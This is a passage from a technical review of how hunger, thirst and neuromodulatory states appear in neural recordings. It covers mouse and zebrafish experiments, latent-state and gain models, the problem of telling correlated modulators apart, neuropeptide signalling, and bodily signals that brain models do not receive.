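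The paper also corrects a weakness in the 2019 analysis. Thirst falls steadily over a session, and a neuron's firing rate may drift for unrelated reasons, so the two often correlate by accident. Allen and colleagues compared each neuron with randomly shuffled data. Richman and colleagues found that this does not remove the accidental correlations, so they instead slid each neuron's whole record along in time, which keeps the slow drift intact. The 35% figure is therefore probably too high. The stimulation result is less vulnerable to this problem because the neurons' firing reversed direction when the light came on late in the session.

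To explain the runs and the sudden switches, the team modelled the goal state as a point wandering over a landscape with three valleys, one each for food, water and everything else. Written with positive bell-shaped bumps, the height of the landscape at position $x$ is

$$U(x) = -\ln\left( sT\,p_w(x) + sH\,p_f(x) + p_o(x) \right)$$

$T$ and $H$ are the current thirst and hunger, and $s$ sets their scale against other needs. The functions $p_w$, $p_f$ and $p_o$ are the bumps centred on the water, food and other valleys. At each small time step $\Delta t$ the point moves by

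$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g\,\Delta t\,\nabla U(x_t) + n\,\Delta t\,\varepsilon_t$$

The slope $\nabla U$ pulls the point downhill with strength $g$, and random noise $\varepsilon_t$ pushes it around with strength $n$. The valley the point is in when the odour arrives determines the choice.

If the valleys are far apart, the water valley is deeper than the food valley by about $\ln(T/H)$, so equal needs give equal depths. The difference is 0.7 when thirst is twice as strong as hunger and 2.3 when it is ten times as strong. A mouse in the food valley stays there until the noise carries it over the ridge, which tends to happen sooner when the food valley is shallow. Each drink lowers $T$ and each bite lowers $H$, both after a two-minute delay, until both valleys have nearly vanished and the mouse stops responding.

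The team fitted the model to the mice's choices alone. The model then predicted features of the neural recordings, such as rapid jumps between the two goal states and the loss of predictive power just before a switch. It also predicted that a longer wait between choices would make a switch more likely, which was true of the mice.

Switching on thirst neurons for ten seconds in hungry mice sometimes made them change to water and sometimes left them eating, as the model implies. When they changed, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. In two mice, repeating the stimulation with no spouts or odours present still moved the neural activity, on average, toward the water-seeking state.

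A model trained on recordings like these could learn which goal a mouse is pursuing, but the goal doesn't always match the mouse's greatest need. A very thirsty mouse partway through a run of food choices would look like a food-seeker. The landscape model also doesn't generate hunger or thirst. The researchers supply the starting values of both and the rule that lowers them.

### Traces in the insula

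Some traces of a drive aren't specific to that drive. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* describes a decoder trained to identify trial outcomes from insular activity in thirsty mice. It also identified outcomes in hungry mice working for food 67% of the time, against 12–15% by chance. The same procedure failed in visual areas. The insula evidently goes through similar patterns on the way to any reward. Allen and colleagues left open whether their brain-wide pattern was specific to thirst or reflected more general arousal. The two-need experiment partly answers that question, since activity in many regions differed between food-seeking and water-seeking mice.

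Human data are sparser and less consistent. *From Thirst to Satiety* used fMRI and found that the right posterior insula's response to water fell in proportion to how much people had drunk. *Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula* used electrodes inside the skull and found that the response to food cues was stronger at 150 to 250 milliseconds when people were full, and stronger at 350 to 450 milliseconds when they were hungry. The study had predicted a stronger response in hungry people throughout.

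### Hunger across a whole zebrafish brain

In larval zebrafish, researchers can study the hypothalamus and the rest of the brain in the same animal. For *A bidirectional network for appetite control in larval zebrafish* (2019), Wee, Song and colleagues kept week-old larvae without food for two hours, then gave them live prey for 15 minutes. Other larvae had prey the whole time. The team then killed the fish, stained their brains for a chemical change that occurs in recently active neurons, and compared the two groups across the whole brain.

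The clearest difference was within the hypothalamus. In all nine repeats of the experiment, when food was present, hungry fish had more activity in the lateral hypothalamus and less in the caudal hypothalamus than fed fish. Without food, hunger had the opposite effect. Activity rose in the caudal region, where the active cells were mostly serotonin neurons, and fell in the lateral region. The longer the fish had gone without food, the larger the reversal when they were fed. After about 30 minutes of feeding, activity in both regions was close to normal, and the fish were hunting at nearly the normal rate.

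The previously hungry fish also had more activity in visual areas, the cerebellum, the hindbrain, the locus coeruleus and the neurons of the vagus nerve. These differences are harder to interpret because, although both groups had prey in front of them, the hungry fish hunted more, and many of these areas control hunting. Staining also gives only one snapshot per fish, so a model could not learn from it how hunger changes over time in an individual.

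In *Whole-brain, all-optical interrogation of neuronal dynamics underlying gut and vascular interoception*, Chen, James and colleagues (2026) filmed nearly every neuron in larval zebrafish, one to three times a second, while ultraviolet light released glucose inside the gut. Neurons responded in the parabrachial nucleus of all six fish, the optic tectum of five and the lateral hypothalamus of four. The mirror-image form of glucose, which the body can't use, did not activate these regions. The fish swam in response to moving stripes much as before, so the experiment shows that the brain responds to glucose in the gut but does not show a change in what the fish wanted.

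### Reconstructing unrecorded areas

NeuroPaint was built to infer activity in missing areas from recorded ones, so it is a natural candidate for inferring hypothalamic activity. It assumes that a modest number of shared patterns, or factors, can describe each area's activity, and that the factors of different areas relate to each other in the same way across animals.

During training, NeuroPaint hides a random share of the recorded areas, up to 60%, and learns to reconstruct their spikes. It replaces each hidden area with a placeholder labelled with the area's name, and uses the same kind of placeholder for areas not recorded in that session. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then estimates factors for every area. The loss penalizes inaccurate spike predictions, changes in the correlations between areas from session to session, and abrupt jumps in the factors.

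*Inpainting the Neural Picture* tested this on two sets of mouse recordings, each covering eight brain areas. One was a subset of the International Brain Laboratory map from 20 mice, and the other was 40 sessions from 16 mice that had to remember which way to lick. In each session the researchers withheld one recorded area and compared the predictions with its real spikes. The score is the share of misfit removed relative to always predicting each neuron's average rate. On the licking data, NeuroPaint scored 0.10 and LFADS, an established method that infers shared patterns from all the recorded neurons, scored 0.08. The highest possible score on these data is unknown, so 0.10 may be better than it looks, but the advantage over LFADS is small.

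The researchers also used some of the withheld area's own spikes to fit a simple readout, which turned the inferred factors into predictions for individual neurons. This step would be impossible for a truly unrecorded area, so the method would provide the area's general patterns but not the activity of particular cells.

A decoder could still identify which tone the mouse had heard with 80% accuracy from the inferred factors for the pallidum, compared with 65% from the real spikes recorded there. For the lateral orbital cortex, accuracy was 50% from the factors, which is chance, and 58% from the real spikes. The pallidum score is high partly because its factors are inferred from the other recorded areas, so they can contain information about the tone from those areas that the few sampled pallidal neurons lacked.

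This sets a limit on filling in the hypothalamus. Let $N$ be the animal's need, $R$ the activity of the recorded areas, and $\hat{H}$ a reconstruction of the hypothalamus computed from $R$. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then applies:

$$I(N;\hat{H}) \le I(N;R)$$

$I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. A hypothalamus reconstructed from the recorded areas can't carry more information about the animal's thirst than those areas do, but it could put that information in a more useful form, such as an estimate of how strongly the thirst neurons are firing.

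To do even that, NeuroPaint would need joint recordings of the relevant hypothalamic nuclei and the cortex, from animals whose needs vary. None of the 16 area selections in its two tests is in the hypothalamus, and its trials last two or four seconds. For some analyses, the team subtracted each factor's average over the trial, which would remove a steady shift like the one that marked thirst in Allen's mice. The computation required rises with the square of the number of areas, so going from eight areas to the 279 in the full map would multiply it by about 1,200, and the researchers expect to need a different design.

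Richman's recordings are closer to what is needed because they cover the frontal cortex and hypothalamus together while hunger and thirst fall over a session. But they come from seven mice, with 169 neurons in the lateral hypothalamic area and 66 in the perifornical nucleus, and the probes did not target the cells that first sense a lack of water or food.

### A trace without its generator

Here a trace means activity in a recorded region that varies with a drive. The generator is the circuit that produces the drive when the body needs something, such as the thirst neurons of the subfornical organ. In normal life the two go together, so a model can use the trace as a stand-in for the generator. They come apart in a full mouse whose thirst neurons a researcher has switched on:

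| | Thirsty mouse | Full mouse | Full mouse, thirst neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the body | Low | Restored | Restored |
| Thirst neurons | Active | Quiet | Active |
| Decoder for orbital cortex | Thirsty | Full | Thirsty |
| Decoder for prelimbic cortex | Thirsty | Full | Full |
| Licking after the water odour | 97% | Stops | 94% |

Allen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each region on natural thirst and satiety, then applied it to activity recorded during the stimulation. Activity in the orbital cortex, agranular insula and secondary motor cortex resembled the thirsty state. Activity in the prelimbic, infralimbic and retrosplenial areas still resembled the sated state, perhaps because these areas track recent drinking or receive signals from the gut. Each region had at most three recordings, so the list of areas may change with more data.

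Suppose a model estimates thirst by adding up evidence from the orbital and prelimbic cortex, measured in log-odds. In ordinary sessions, each area contributes 2 when the mouse is thirsty and −2 when it is not, so the total of 4 or −4 gives a 98% or 2% chance of thirst. During the stimulation, the orbital cortex contributes 2 and the prelimbic cortex −2, so the estimate is 50% even though the mouse licks after nearly every water odour. With only orbital recordings the estimate would be 88%, and with only prelimbic recordings 12%. The model could not have learned which area to rely on, because the two agreed in the ordinary sessions it was trained on.

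*Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex* (Livneh, Sugden and colleagues, 2020) found that ongoing activity in the insula follows the body's actual condition, regardless of what the animal is doing, how aroused it is, or whether its hunger and thirst neurons are active. This seems to conflict with the thirst-like activity in the agranular insula of Allen's mice, though the insula has several parts and the two teams may have sampled different ones. A model trained on the kind of activity that Livneh recorded would predict well whether the mouse needed water, but poorly whether it was about to drink.

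The problem is worse for a model that has to predict the future without new recordings. Suppose the data stop just before the light comes on. The mouse has ignored dozens of water odours, so the model's best prediction is that it will ignore the next one too, but the real mouse licks. The model would also fail to predict thirst that returns naturally. A mouse left without water for a day gets thirsty because cells in its hypothalamus respond to its blood, and the model includes neither. Thirst only ever fell in these sessions, so the model would not have learned how a sated mouse becomes thirsty again.

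Traces of thirst in the rest of the brain are still useful for modelling. Allen and colleagues describe thirst as setting the starting conditions for the brain's response to a smell. If a researcher set a model's internal state to "thirsty", the model might respond to the water odour much as a thirsty mouse's brain does. It would represent the effects of thirst on perception and action, but it couldn't become thirsty by itself.

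Hunger can also outlast the neural activity that generates it. In earlier mouse experiments by Chen and colleagues, an hour of AgRP stimulation made full mice eat heavily after the light had gone off. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports the same lasting effect, and also that AgRP neurons become more active within seconds when a mouse loses access to food. A model therefore could not infer the activity of these neurons from an animal's eagerness to eat. But if the lasting change appears in the regions researchers record, hunger would be easier to model from those regions, at least for the half hour or so that the effect is known to survive a delay.

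## Neuromodulators as an unrecorded state that changes neural responses

In Allen's mice, the smell that signaled water set off strong activity across the brain when the animals were thirsty and a weaker, briefer response after they had drunk enough. Neuromodulators are probably one reason for the difference. Standard recordings don't measure these chemicals, so a brain model trained on such recordings has to treat the neuromodulatory state as a latent variable and infer it from its effects on the recorded neurons.

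### Gain, excitability and learning

Suppose a neuron stays silent until its input passes a threshold and then fires in proportion to the excess:

$$r = g \cdot \max(0,\; I - \theta)$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate, $I$ is the input, $\theta$ is the threshold and $g$ is the gain, the slope of the response. With $g = 1$ and $\theta = 10$, inputs of 20 and 30 produce 10 and 20 spikes per second. A neuromodulator that raises the gain to 1.5 changes those rates to 15 and 30. One that makes the cell more excitable by lowering the threshold to 5 changes them to 15 and 25. The weaker input produces 15 spikes per second in both cases, but only the higher gain widens the difference between the responses to the two inputs.

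Serotonin, for example, can change neural responses through its 5-HT2A receptor, which is also the main target of the psychedelic drug psilocybin. According to *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (2026), activating this receptor reduces the leak of potassium out of cortical cells, which brings their voltage closer to the firing threshold.

Small changes in gain can alter a whole network's output. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes a network trained to classify a picture of a plane as it slowly turned into a shark. The researchers then changed the gain, which is the slope of the units' response curves. With higher gain the network's output switched to "shark" earlier, and with lower gain it switched later, although the pictures and the connections stayed the same.

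Neuromodulators also affect learning. A simple rule for the change in a connection's strength is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, m\, u\, v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $m$ is the level of the modulator. When $m$ is zero, the two neurons can fire together all day without the connection changing. Dopamine's role as a teaching signal is of this kind. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can imitate shifts in gain and excitability through its internal variables, but it usually has no equivalent of this effect on learning.

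The effect on gain is the easiest to write as a model with a hidden state:

$$y_t = g(z_t)\, f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad z_t = \rho\, z_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

The recorded response $y_t$ is the neuron's ordinary response to the input, $f(x_t)$, multiplied by a gain that depends on the state $z_t$, plus noise $\varepsilon_t$. The state drifts through small random changes $\eta_t$, and $\rho$ sets how slowly it drifts. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and $\rho = 0.99$, a change in the state takes about 10 seconds to fade to a third of its size.

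A model can recover this state because many neurons share it. If the gain rises from 1 to 1.3, a neuron expected to fire 10 spikes in some period is now expected to fire 13. Chance alone moves a count of 10 by about 3, so one neuron gives almost no evidence of the change. Across 100 such neurons, the expected total rises from 1,000 to 1,300, while chance moves it by only about 32.

That calculation wrongly assumes that every neuron has the same sensitivity. Hearing Health Foundation's *Not All Neurons Are Created Equal* describes two classes of excitatory cell in the mouse auditory cortex, one projecting to the thalamus and the other within the cortex, that carry different receptors for the arousal-related modulators. *Coupling of pupil- and neuronal population dynamics reveals diverse influences of arousal* reports that regions of the human cortex also differ in their sensitivity. Each neuron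 therefore needs its own function $g$. This function may also need to be nonlinear, since the auditory cortex represents sounds best at moderate arousal, according to *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains optimal coding at moderate arousal*.

### Methods for inferring the state

A hidden Markov model assumes that the brain is always in one of a few discrete states and jumps between them with fixed probabilities. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes a version in which each state has its own average activity and pattern of correlations between signals. Fitting the model means estimating these averages and correlations together with the jump probabilities. If the chance of staying in a state is 0.98 per 10-millisecond step, an average visit lasts 50 steps, or half a second.

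*Top-down coordination of local cortical state during selective attention* applied the method to visual areas V1 and V4, which each alternate between an active "On" phase and a quiet "Off" phase, giving four joint states. When the pupil was larger before a trial, periods with both areas On lasted longer and periods with both Off were shorter, so the inferred states partly reflected arousal. The method suits abrupt changes, and it would need a long chain of states to approximate a drive that fades over an hour, as thirst did in Allen's sessions.

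State-space models let the hidden state vary continuously. In the general form given by *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), the state at each step depends on the previous state, outside input and noise, and the recorded activity is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the state. The gain model above is a special case. Other state-space models let the state change how neurons influence one another. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* does this for the worm *C. elegans*.

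Both kinds of model will capture any slow change that affects many neurons, including probe drift or the animal getting bored. Identifying the result as noradrenaline or serotonin requires separate evidence.

Another approach is to measure a sign of the state and feed it to the network, as Wang and colleagues did with pupil size and running speed. *Pupil fluctuations track rapid changes in adrenergic and cholinergic activity in cortex* reports that activity in the fibres that release noradrenaline and acetylcholine, filmed in the mouse cortex, followed pupil size. Noradrenaline fibres followed it mainly over cycles of about 2.5 to 33 seconds, and acetylcholine fibres over longer cycles. *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal* (Collins, Francis and colleagues, 2023) found that both types of fibre track arousal at sites up to 4 mm apart.

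Pupil size reflects at least two neuromodulators, and *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation* concludes that it is probably an unreliable measure of either. The mix may also depend on how far the pupil widens. *The Pupil‐Brain System at Rest* cites evidence that small dilations occur with acetylcholine alone and large ones with both.

*Contributions of the Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine System to Pupil-Linked Arousal* (Weiss, 2026) compared spontaneous pupil dilations with dilations of similar size that followed light stimulation of the locus coeruleus. The electrical rhythms of the cortex differed markedly between the two, and a neural network could tell them apart. A model given only the pupil trace would have no basis for distinguishing them.

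Some researchers build the modulator into the network's structure. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, coupled a main network of 100 units to a small one that changes ten times more slowly and rescales the main network's connections:

$$W(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(z)\, \ell_k r_k^{\top}$$

$W$ is the main network's table of connection strengths. Each product $\ell_k r_k^{\top}$ is a fixed pattern of connections, and $s_k(z)$, between 0 and 1, is the strength the small network currently gives that pattern. The team trained both networks on three tasks that required reporting an angle or its opposite, immediately or from memory. They then froze the main network and retrained only the 20-unit modulatory network on a fourth task. It learned the task more consistently than an ordinary network with retrained input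 connections, even though the ordinary network had more adjustable numbers.

The result shows that a slow signal can redirect a network to a new task by rescaling its fixed wiring, which is plausibly what a drive does to a cortex. However, Costacurta and colleagues trained their model on tasks and did not fit it to recordings. The signals $s_k$ are learned to improve task performance and need not correspond to any real chemical.

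### Reconstructing cortical activity from the pupil

In *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025), Raut and colleagues argued that much of the brain's slow, spontaneous activity reflects a single arousal process that also extends through the body. If so, it should be possible to reconstruct activity across the cortex from the pupil, provided the pupil tracks that process well enough.

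One pupil measurement is not enough, for the same reason that a single photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging. A second photograph taken a moment earlier does. Delay embedding applies this idea by describing each moment with a list of past values:

$$h(t) = \big(p(t),\; p(t-\tau),\; p(t-2\tau),\; \dots,\; p(t-(m-1)\tau)\big)$$

Here $p$ is pupil diameter, $\tau$ is the delay and $m$ is the number of copies. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that for a noiseless system with $d$ underlying variables, $2d + 1$ copies of one measurement are enough to reconstruct the system's state, up to a smooth distortion. Real data are noisy, and more copies can help. In *Predicting brain activity from arousal measurements*, an undergraduate thesis that reimplements the method, Sbarbati (2025) tried it on a simulated system of three variables. Standard tests suggested that about 4 copies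 would be enough, but 30 worked best.

Raut's experiments filmed the pupils of awake mice while recording calcium, metabolism and blood oxygen across the cortex. A neural network compressed delayed copies of the pupil signal into a few latent variables and used them to predict the cortical images. The predictions were accurate for changes on the scale of seconds, and the team extended the approach to behavioural and electrical recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of mouse data.

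*Cortical Networks Relating to Arousal Are Differentially Coupled to Neural Activity* compared pupil size with the average voltage signal across the cortex, without delayed copies, and found a peak correlation of about 0.5, which corresponds to about 25% of the variance explained. Sbarbati reads Raut's results as suggesting that arousal accounts for more neural variance than researchers usually attribute to it.

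This is encouraging for recovering internal states from ordinary recordings, but arousal is not specific to one drive. Richman's mice alternated between seeking food and seeking water, and nothing in the pupil result suggests that a pupil trace would show which they were seeking. The relation between pupil and brain activity may also change with brain state. *Decoding the brain state-dependent relationship between pupil dynamics and resting state fMRI* found that the relation between pupil and fMRI signals differed from scan to scan in anaesthetised rats, so the scans had to be sorted into groups before decoding, though anaesthesia may exaggerate the problem.

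### Changing noradrenaline directly

Noradrenaline is the modulator that researchers most often associate with the pupil. In *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone*, Martinez de Paz, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it produces the arousal pattern. Using functional ultrasound in awake mice, they found that when the pupil widened, either spontaneously or after a sensory stimulus, a wave of blood-flow changes spread from deep regions to the cortex. They then used light to hold locus coeruleus activity above or below its usual level. This changed the size of the blood signal across the brain but left the arousal-linked dynamics largely intact.

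The first author's thesis, *Spatiotemporal characterization of large-scale brain activity upon generalized arousal transitions* (Martínez de Paz, 2026), reports that drugs that removed noradrenaline's influence changed the cortical part of the wave but not the subcortical part. Most large datasets come from the cortex, so a model trained on them would learn from the part of the wave that depends on noradrenaline.

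Zerbi, Floriou-Servou and colleagues found evidence of larger effects. When they activated the locus coeruleus in mice during fMRI, connectivity across the brain increased strongly, meaning that the signals of different regions rose and fell together more. Both findings can be right, because regions could become more synchronised while arousal still reaches them in the same order.

Both experiments measured blood, and noradrenaline acts on blood vessels as well as on neurons. Rauscher, Fomin-Thunemann and colleagues (2026), in *The neurovascular impulse response function differentially reflects intrinsic neuromodulation across cortical regions*, imaged calcium, noradrenaline and blood together in awake mice. Neuronal activity alone predicted the blood signal with a correlation of 0.32. Adding noradrenaline raised this to 0.60, while adding a time-shifted noradrenaline trace as a control raised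 it only to 0.37. Noradrenaline consistently acted to narrow the vessels. At high arousal, neuronal activity became more synchronised across cortical regions, while blood signals became less synchronised between some of them.

In zebrafish, *Globally patterned locus coeruleus-norepinephrine neuron-pericyte coupling orchestrates brain-wide vascular dynamics* (2025) reports that noradrenaline neurons help to coordinate blood flow throughout the brain. The change in signal size in the ultrasound study may therefore come partly from blood vessels. Models trained on fMRI have the same problem, because vessels narrowing during excitement could change the signal in a way that looks like a change in neural activity.

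Raut's result and the ultrasound result are compatible, because the pupil can be an excellent summary of arousal even if no single chemical behind it produces the whole pattern. A model can therefore infer arousal correctly without having learned what noradrenaline does.

### Two modulators that rise together

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two modulators, $a$ and $b$, both raise a neuron's gain:

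$$g = 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b$$

Suppose two neuromodulators, with levels $a$ and $b$, set a neuron's gain to $g = 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b$. If $a = b$ in every recording, a model that includes only $a$ will learn $g = 1 + 0.6a$ and fit the data perfectly. If a drug then blocks $b$ while $a$ stays at 1, the true gain is 1.3, but the model predicts 1.6. For an input that produces 10 spikes at a gain of 1, the neuron fires 13 spikes and the model predicts 16.

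| Condition | True gain | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recording, both at 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary recording, both at 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $b$ blocked, $a$ at 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| $a$ blocked, $b$ at 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Measuring both modulators would not solve the problem. When $a$ always equals $b$, every formula whose weights on $a$ and $b$ add up to 0.6 fits equally well, including $1 + 0.6a$, $1 + 0.6b$ and $1 + 0.9a - 0.3b$. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these formulas.

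Real modulators are rarely in perfect step, and then the question becomes how much data it takes. If the correlation between them is $c$, the uncertainty (variance) of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - c^{2}}$$

compared with modulators that vary independently. That is about 5 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99, and a model would need roughly that many times more data to compensate. The different speeds of noradrenaline and acetylcholine help here, as do the small pupil dilations in which acetylcholine seems to act alone. Long recordings with both chemicals measured might separate them without any intervention.

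Interventions are much more efficient. The most direct approach is to record the same neurons with the same inputs in four conditions: neither modulator raised, only $a$, only $b$, and both. The single-modulator conditions give the two weights. The formula above assumes that the two effects add, which may not be true in a brain, and the condition with both modulators tests this. Experimenters can produce these conditions with drugs that block one modulator's receptors, or with light that silences or activates the cells that release it.

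The experimenter has to check that the intervention changed only one modulator. *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation* notes that locus coeruleus fibres reach the basal forebrain and can excite its acetylcholine cells. Stimulating the locus coeruleus could therefore raise both noradrenaline and acetylcholine, leaving their weights as hard to separate as before. Applying a blocking drug only to the recorded patch of cortex, or measuring both chemicals during the experiment, would reduce this risk.

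Rauscher's data contain a real example of the same problem. Acetylcholine followed the slow component of neuronal calcium so closely (correlation 0.70) that adding it did not improve the prediction of blood flow. A modeller could reasonably leave it out and lose nothing on ordinary data. But we can infer little from this about an animal whose acetylcholine cells were dying or that had taken a drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors.

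A brain model of a hungry animal is most useful when it can predict something outside the training data, such as how an appetite-suppressing drug would change the animal's responses. In such cases, neuromodulators that normally change together no longer do.

### Measuring the chemicals with fluorescent sensors

Biologists can now make neurons produce a sensor that glows when a particular modulator is present. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* explains that the sensor consists of a fluorescent protein inside a protein that binds the modulator. When the modulator binds, the sensor changes shape, which changes its brightness. Rauscher's team used sensors of this type.

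Sensor speed limits which changes in noradrenaline can be recorded. *Subtype-resolved norepinephrine imaging with an engineered α1D-adrenergic receptor indicator* (Rohner, Kagiampaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new noradrenaline sensor that, in cultured cells, switches on in about 0.2 seconds and off with a time constant of 6.75 seconds. One second after the noradrenaline has gone, the sensor would still glow at about 86% of its peak, and it would take about 15 seconds to fall to 10%. Activity in noradrenaline fibres follows pupil size over cycles as short as 2.5 seconds, so this sensor would blur the fastest changes.

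Rauscher's mice each carried a sensor for either noradrenaline or acetylcholine, so the experiment couldn't show how the two varied together in one animal. Measuring both at once requires sensors of different colours. *Next-generation multicolor indicators for in vivo imaging of norepinephrine* (Rohner, Curreli and colleagues, 2026) introduced noradrenaline sensors in several colours. *Fluorescent Labeling Methods for Brain Structure Research* describes a far-red dopamine sensor that works alongside existing sensors for other modulators, with a demonstration in cultured neurons.

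These tools make the two-modulator problem solvable in mice, one small area of the brain at a time. Coverage is still sparse, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides at scale harder than recording neural activity. The sensors also require genetically modifying the neurons, so they can't be used in ordinary recordings from people.

### Neuropeptides and signalling without synapses

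Noradrenaline and serotonin are a small part of the brain's slow chemical signalling. Neurons also release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that diffuse through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. Hunger neurons, for example, use neuropeptide Y to act on other parts of the hypothalamus. Neither a wiring diagram nor a spike recording shows these signals.

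Researchers have mapped neuropeptide links most completely in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) counts two neurons as linked if one makes a peptide, the other makes a receptor that responds to it in laboratory tests, and their fibres run in the same bundle. By this conservative definition, 34% of all possible links exist, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the peptide-linked pairs also have a chemical synapse between them. One type of neuron has no chemical synapses but has strong peptide links in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

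*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) describes the network formed by the worm's monoamines, which include dopamine and serotonin, as star-shaped, with a few cells signaling to many. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) combines peptide and monoamine signaling and gives an average of about 79 partners per neuron, compared with about 8 through synapses. In its simulations, the peptide and monoamine links typically did not generate large-scale activity by themselves, which fits the idea that they mostly adjust how neurons respond to other input.

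These maps are based on which genes each cell uses, so they show which signals are possible. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured signals that actually occur by activating neurons one at a time in 113 worms while filming the rest of the head. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, and about 6% of the pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response.

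The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in cells that carry receptors for its peptides. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing peptides and monoamines, those responses were weak or absent. A search for other pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but not in mutants found 53, some of which communicated in under a second. Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a lower bound.

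They also compared ways of predicting the worm's spontaneous activity. A simulation built from the wiring diagram did fairly poorly, and one built from the measured responses did better. This favours models based on activity over models based on wiring alone, since activity already includes whatever the peptides contribute. But the measurements came from stimulating each neuron in turn. Recordings of spontaneous activity alone would have shown only which neurons tend to be active together, not whether a peptide link or a shared input was the cause.

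How much of this carries over to mammals is uncertain. Most neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and several peptide receptors, so they have the molecules needed for this kind of signalling. But Randi and colleagues note that diffusion suits a tiny animal and may be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain. Researchers have also recognised such networks in a fruit fly, a sea anemone and now the freshwater polyp Hydra (De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues, 2026, *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*).

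### Receptor-based whole-brain models

Researchers cannot use sensors or single-cell stimulation on this scale in human brains, but they have maps of how different receptors are distributed across the cortex. Some whole-brain simulations use them. These simulations represent each region by a few average quantities, such as mean firing rate, and link the regions according to a map of the brain's long-range connections. A modeller can then make a simulated drug act more strongly in regions with more of its receptors.

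*A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* describes a simulation of psilocybin along these lines. Stimulating the model's 5-HT2A receptors made its activity fluctuate more strongly and in more complex ways, as seen in recordings from people on the drug. A related model of anaesthetics reproduces features of the anaesthetised brain.

Such models don't need to contain the raphe nuclei or the locus coeruleus. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) explains that modellers can approximate the effects of these nuclei by changing the gain or background input of each region, either according to receptor maps or by fitting a few control variables to data from different brain states. This applies the gain model to whole regions. Its advantage over a purely learned model is that the receptor map limits which patterns of gain a given chemical can produce. If two modulators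 always rise together but have different receptor maps, their effects differ from region to region and are easier to tell apart.

Bossard and colleagues nonetheless warn that a match with whole-brain data does not identify a unique molecular cause. Their example represents receptors through changes in the speed and strength of excitation and inhibition, and different chemicals can produce similar changes.

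The larger gap for modelling drives is that the modeller has to supply the level of each neuromodulator. A receptor map shows where serotonin would act if its level rose, but not when hunger, fear or a good meal would raise it, because that depends on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that the model omits. To simulate a hungry person, a modeller would have to set the levels by hand or infer them from recordings of hungry people.

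Most attempts at brain emulation largely omit neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also found that passive recordings often don't contain enough information to determine a model's parameters, and the two-modulator problem is one case of this. They add that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so it is hard to decide what to measure first. To find out, they propose collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and testing which details make a difference.

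## Signals from the body that a disembodied model does not receive

The brain both produces and responds to neuromodulators, but many of the signals that set a drive come from elsewhere in the body. Fat cells, the stomach, the adrenal glands and the immune system release substances into the blood, and the vagus nerve carries other signals. The brain responds by releasing hormones and by making the animal eat, drink, rest or fight, which changes the signals it receives. Brain models trained on neural recordings neither receive these signals nor affect them.

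### The main loops

| Signal | What it reflects | Where the body detects it | Speed | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood salt concentration | Water loss or a salty meal | Lamina terminalis, at the front of the hypothalamus | Minutes to hours | Drinking |
| Glucose | Fuel available now | Hypothalamus, brainstem, gut, and the vein from gut to liver | Minutes | Eating when it falls low |
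| Leptin, from fat | Fat stores | Hypothalamus, especially the arcuate nucleus | Hours to days | Persistent hunger when it is low |
| Ghrelin, from the stomach | Time since the last meal | Arcuate nucleus | Minutes to hours | More appetite before meals |
| Vagus nerve activity | Stretch and contents of the gut, state of the heart and lungs | Brainstem | Seconds to minutes | Ending meals and bouts of drinking |
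| Adrenaline and cortisol | Threat or exertion | Adrenaline mostly in the body, cortisol in the hippocampus, amygdala and hypothalamus | Seconds for adrenaline, tens of minutes for cortisol | Alertness, then changes in appetite and memory |
| Sex hormones | Reproductive state | Hypothalamus and amygdala | Hours to weeks | Sexual interest, aggression, parental care |
| Immune signals | Infection or injury | Vagus nerve, the brain's blood vessels, and areas that lack the blood–brain barrier | An hour or more | Tiredness, poor appetite, avoiding company |

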